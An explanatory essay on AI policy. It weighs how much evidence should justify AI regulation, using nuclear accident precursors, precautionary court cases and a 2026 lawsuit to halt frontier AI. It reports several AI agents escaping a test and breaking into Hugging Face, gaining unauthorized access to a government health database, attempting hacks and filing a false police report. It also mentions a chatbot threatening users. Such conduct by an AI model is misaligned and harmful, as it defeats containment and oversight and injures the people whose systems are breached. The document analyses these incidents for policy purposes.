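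Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They consider ignorance about a risk a reason to require the label now, even though it can be a reason to postpone a ban. They list 15 process measures for AI, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, periodic reports on how people use a model after release, and whistleblower protections.

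Some argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never occurred. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers because a plaintiff might later obtain the document. A legal duty to document risks would reduce the incentive to stay silent.

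Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that Casado or Bommasani is using it as one. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against grouping together everyone who makes this demand.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their proposal. The first is that its 15 measures would burden developers. They reply that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones. This reply is less convincing for small companies, which have made no such promises. The second objection is that the resulting information will lead to stricter rules. They accept that it might, but only by persuading policymakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. A process rule can produce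 little evidence if its reporting threshold is high, as in California's SB 53.

Bommasani's later work is closer to this view. He was a lead writer of the June 2025 California report, which counts modeling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. The report recommends disclosure requirements, outside evaluation and reporting of harmful events, all of which resemble items on Casper's list. But it still advises policymakers to "center their calculus around the *marginal risk*."

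Bommasani and colleagues argue that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without watching one explode. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks because physics can predict what a bomb will do, but no comparable theory predicts how often a person with a chatbot will succeed in making a weapon.

Bommasani and Casper now seem to agree that governments should require companies to produce more evidence. Casado's wording is stricter, since a new reporting duty would also depart from existing rules. The harder disagreement is over what could justify a substantive limit, such as a ban on releasing a model. If the feared event is irreversible, regulators cannot sensibly wait to observe it, so they have to rely on trials and modeling.

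*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models one such event, an epidemic that a lone attacker or a very small group starts with an engineered virus. It combines security experts' reasoning with numerical estimates, which shows the overall uncertainty and which premises the experts dispute. A court might accept an estimate like this as a well-supported prediction under *Turner*. But the *Gulf South* court rejected a cancer model built on a single rat experiment, which suggests that judges would examine the estimate's inputs closely.

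### Do near misses predict disasters?

Providers' records would be much more useful if analysts could estimate the chance of large events from small ones. Nuclear regulators have tried to do this since the late 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies accident precursors, which are events at power plants that could have led to damage to the reactor's core. Its analysts start with what failed and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. For example, if two of three safeguards failed and the third fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the chance of core damage was 1 in 1,000.

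Two well-known accident precursors occurred at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 1977, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a similar fault and a similar mistake led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, but the commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

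Precursors are harder to turn into a reliable forecast. An early study added up the probabilities for events between 1969 and 1979 and estimated roughly two to five core-damage accidents per 1,000 years of reactor operation. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident, although the study's lower figure implies about eight. The method may have exaggerated the risk, or operators may have fixed the problems that the precursors revealed.

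The calculation also requires a failure rate for each remaining safeguard. Engineers can estimate that rate for a valve by testing it thousands of times. An AI provider can measure how often its classifier misses a dangerous request, but nobody knows how often would-be attackers fail in the laboratory or lose interest. Attackers look for weak points, so safeguards that seem independent may fail together. In the bird flu case, classifiers limited the researcher to weaker models. The researcher may have been trying to prevent a disaster, which is one reason no one can say how close the case came to causing one.

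Accident pyramids are based on a 1931 estimate by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. Critics have objected that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that small and large accidents often have different causes.

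The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, supports the second criticism. BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. That rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls, which have little to do with whether a tower overfills with flammable liquid.

Phishing bans are a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, which might not change at all if a provider halved the fraud on its service. A near miss is more informative when it shares a cause with the feared disaster. The incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face is relevant to loss of control, because the same failures of containment and monitoring could do more damage with a more capable model.

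People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a good precursor. Casper and colleagues use *Challenger* as a warning against relying on a record of success, but NASA also knew that hot gas had damaged the rocket boosters' rubber seals on several earlier flights. Some engineers saw a danger, while managers took the safe landings as proof that the seals could tolerate the damage.

A company can less easily dismiss a near miss if it has said in advance what would count as one. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would then have to tell a government agency, within 24 hours, about any event that weakened a claim in that argument. Ortega notes that reporting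 systems in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences already include near misses or early signs of harm.

Under this rule, the biological cases would be reportable if Anthropic's argument depended on keeping users in certain countries away from its models. Nobody would have to show an injury or a hostile purpose. A company might respond by writing claims so vague that no event could weaken them, so the agency would need to review the argument before the model's release.

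### Laws that act before an injury

Some laws allow the government to act on a danger without proof of actual harm. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health." In 1973 the EPA ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline. Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, argued that the agency had to prove actual harm from lead in car exhaust.

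In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's rule limiting lead in gasoline by five votes to four. Judge Wright wrote that "endanger" means something less than actual harm, and that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can be enough. Because the statute was precautionary and the science unsettled, the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect." Later data supported the EPA. Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37 percent as the use of leaded gasoline declined.

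*Ethyl* would help an AI regulator only if Congress passed a law with similar wording. The benzene case shows that a different statute can require proof of a significant risk before the agency regulates. The EPA also had more evidence than an AI regulator would have today. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in large doses, and scientists had measured it in air, dust and blood. The main dispute was about how much harm lead from cars did.

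Private plaintiffs find it harder to win on risk alone. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railroad worker whose employer had exposed him to asbestos feared cancer but had no symptoms. The Supreme Court held that the federal law on railroad injuries did not allow him to recover damages for his distress.

A lawsuit over a possible global catastrophe also failed. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them the right to sue. It added that the US government did not control the collider. Physicists also had much stronger evidence from the absence of past harm than AI companies do. They calculated that natural cosmic rays had already carried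 out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's research programs on Earth without destroying it.

Courts are more willing to stop a threatened harm if plaintiffs can show how it would happen. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site and remove the waste, although the site had not yet injured anyone. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts explained how the ground could sink and let the chemicals escape. The court found that a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety) was highly probable and that it did not have to wait for one to occur before acting.

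### The suit to halt frontier AI

A California court now faces a similar question about AI. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new advanced models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and also alleges a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

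- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the defendants' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also quotes Elon Musk of SpaceX on "civilization destruction" and Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

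These quotations vary in value as evidence. Altman made his prediction before he ran OpenAI, so it may not count as the company's statement. Amodei's 25 percent is a personal judgment, and "really, really badly" could cover many outcomes. Anthropic's stock market filing is better evidence because a company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, although this also gives it a reason to list every conceivable risk. Anthropic warned there that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. None of these statements explains how a disaster would happen, whereas the experts in *Wilsonville* did.

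The incidents in the complaint may therefore matter more. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the complaint describes AI agents that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these accounts are accurate, the agents acted without human direction, and the incidents would support an order against those specific failures. To justify halting all frontier development, the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that such incidents are precursors of something much worse. The companies can answer that developers outside the case would carry on, so the order might not reduce the danger much.

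The nonprofits must also show that they have the right to sue, which under California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the threats from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement without proving that AI has injured any member of the public. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of November 13.

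State governments have asked for less sweeping orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Both orders would let development continue under conditions, so a judge who doubted the catastrophic forecasts might still grant them because of harms that have already happened.
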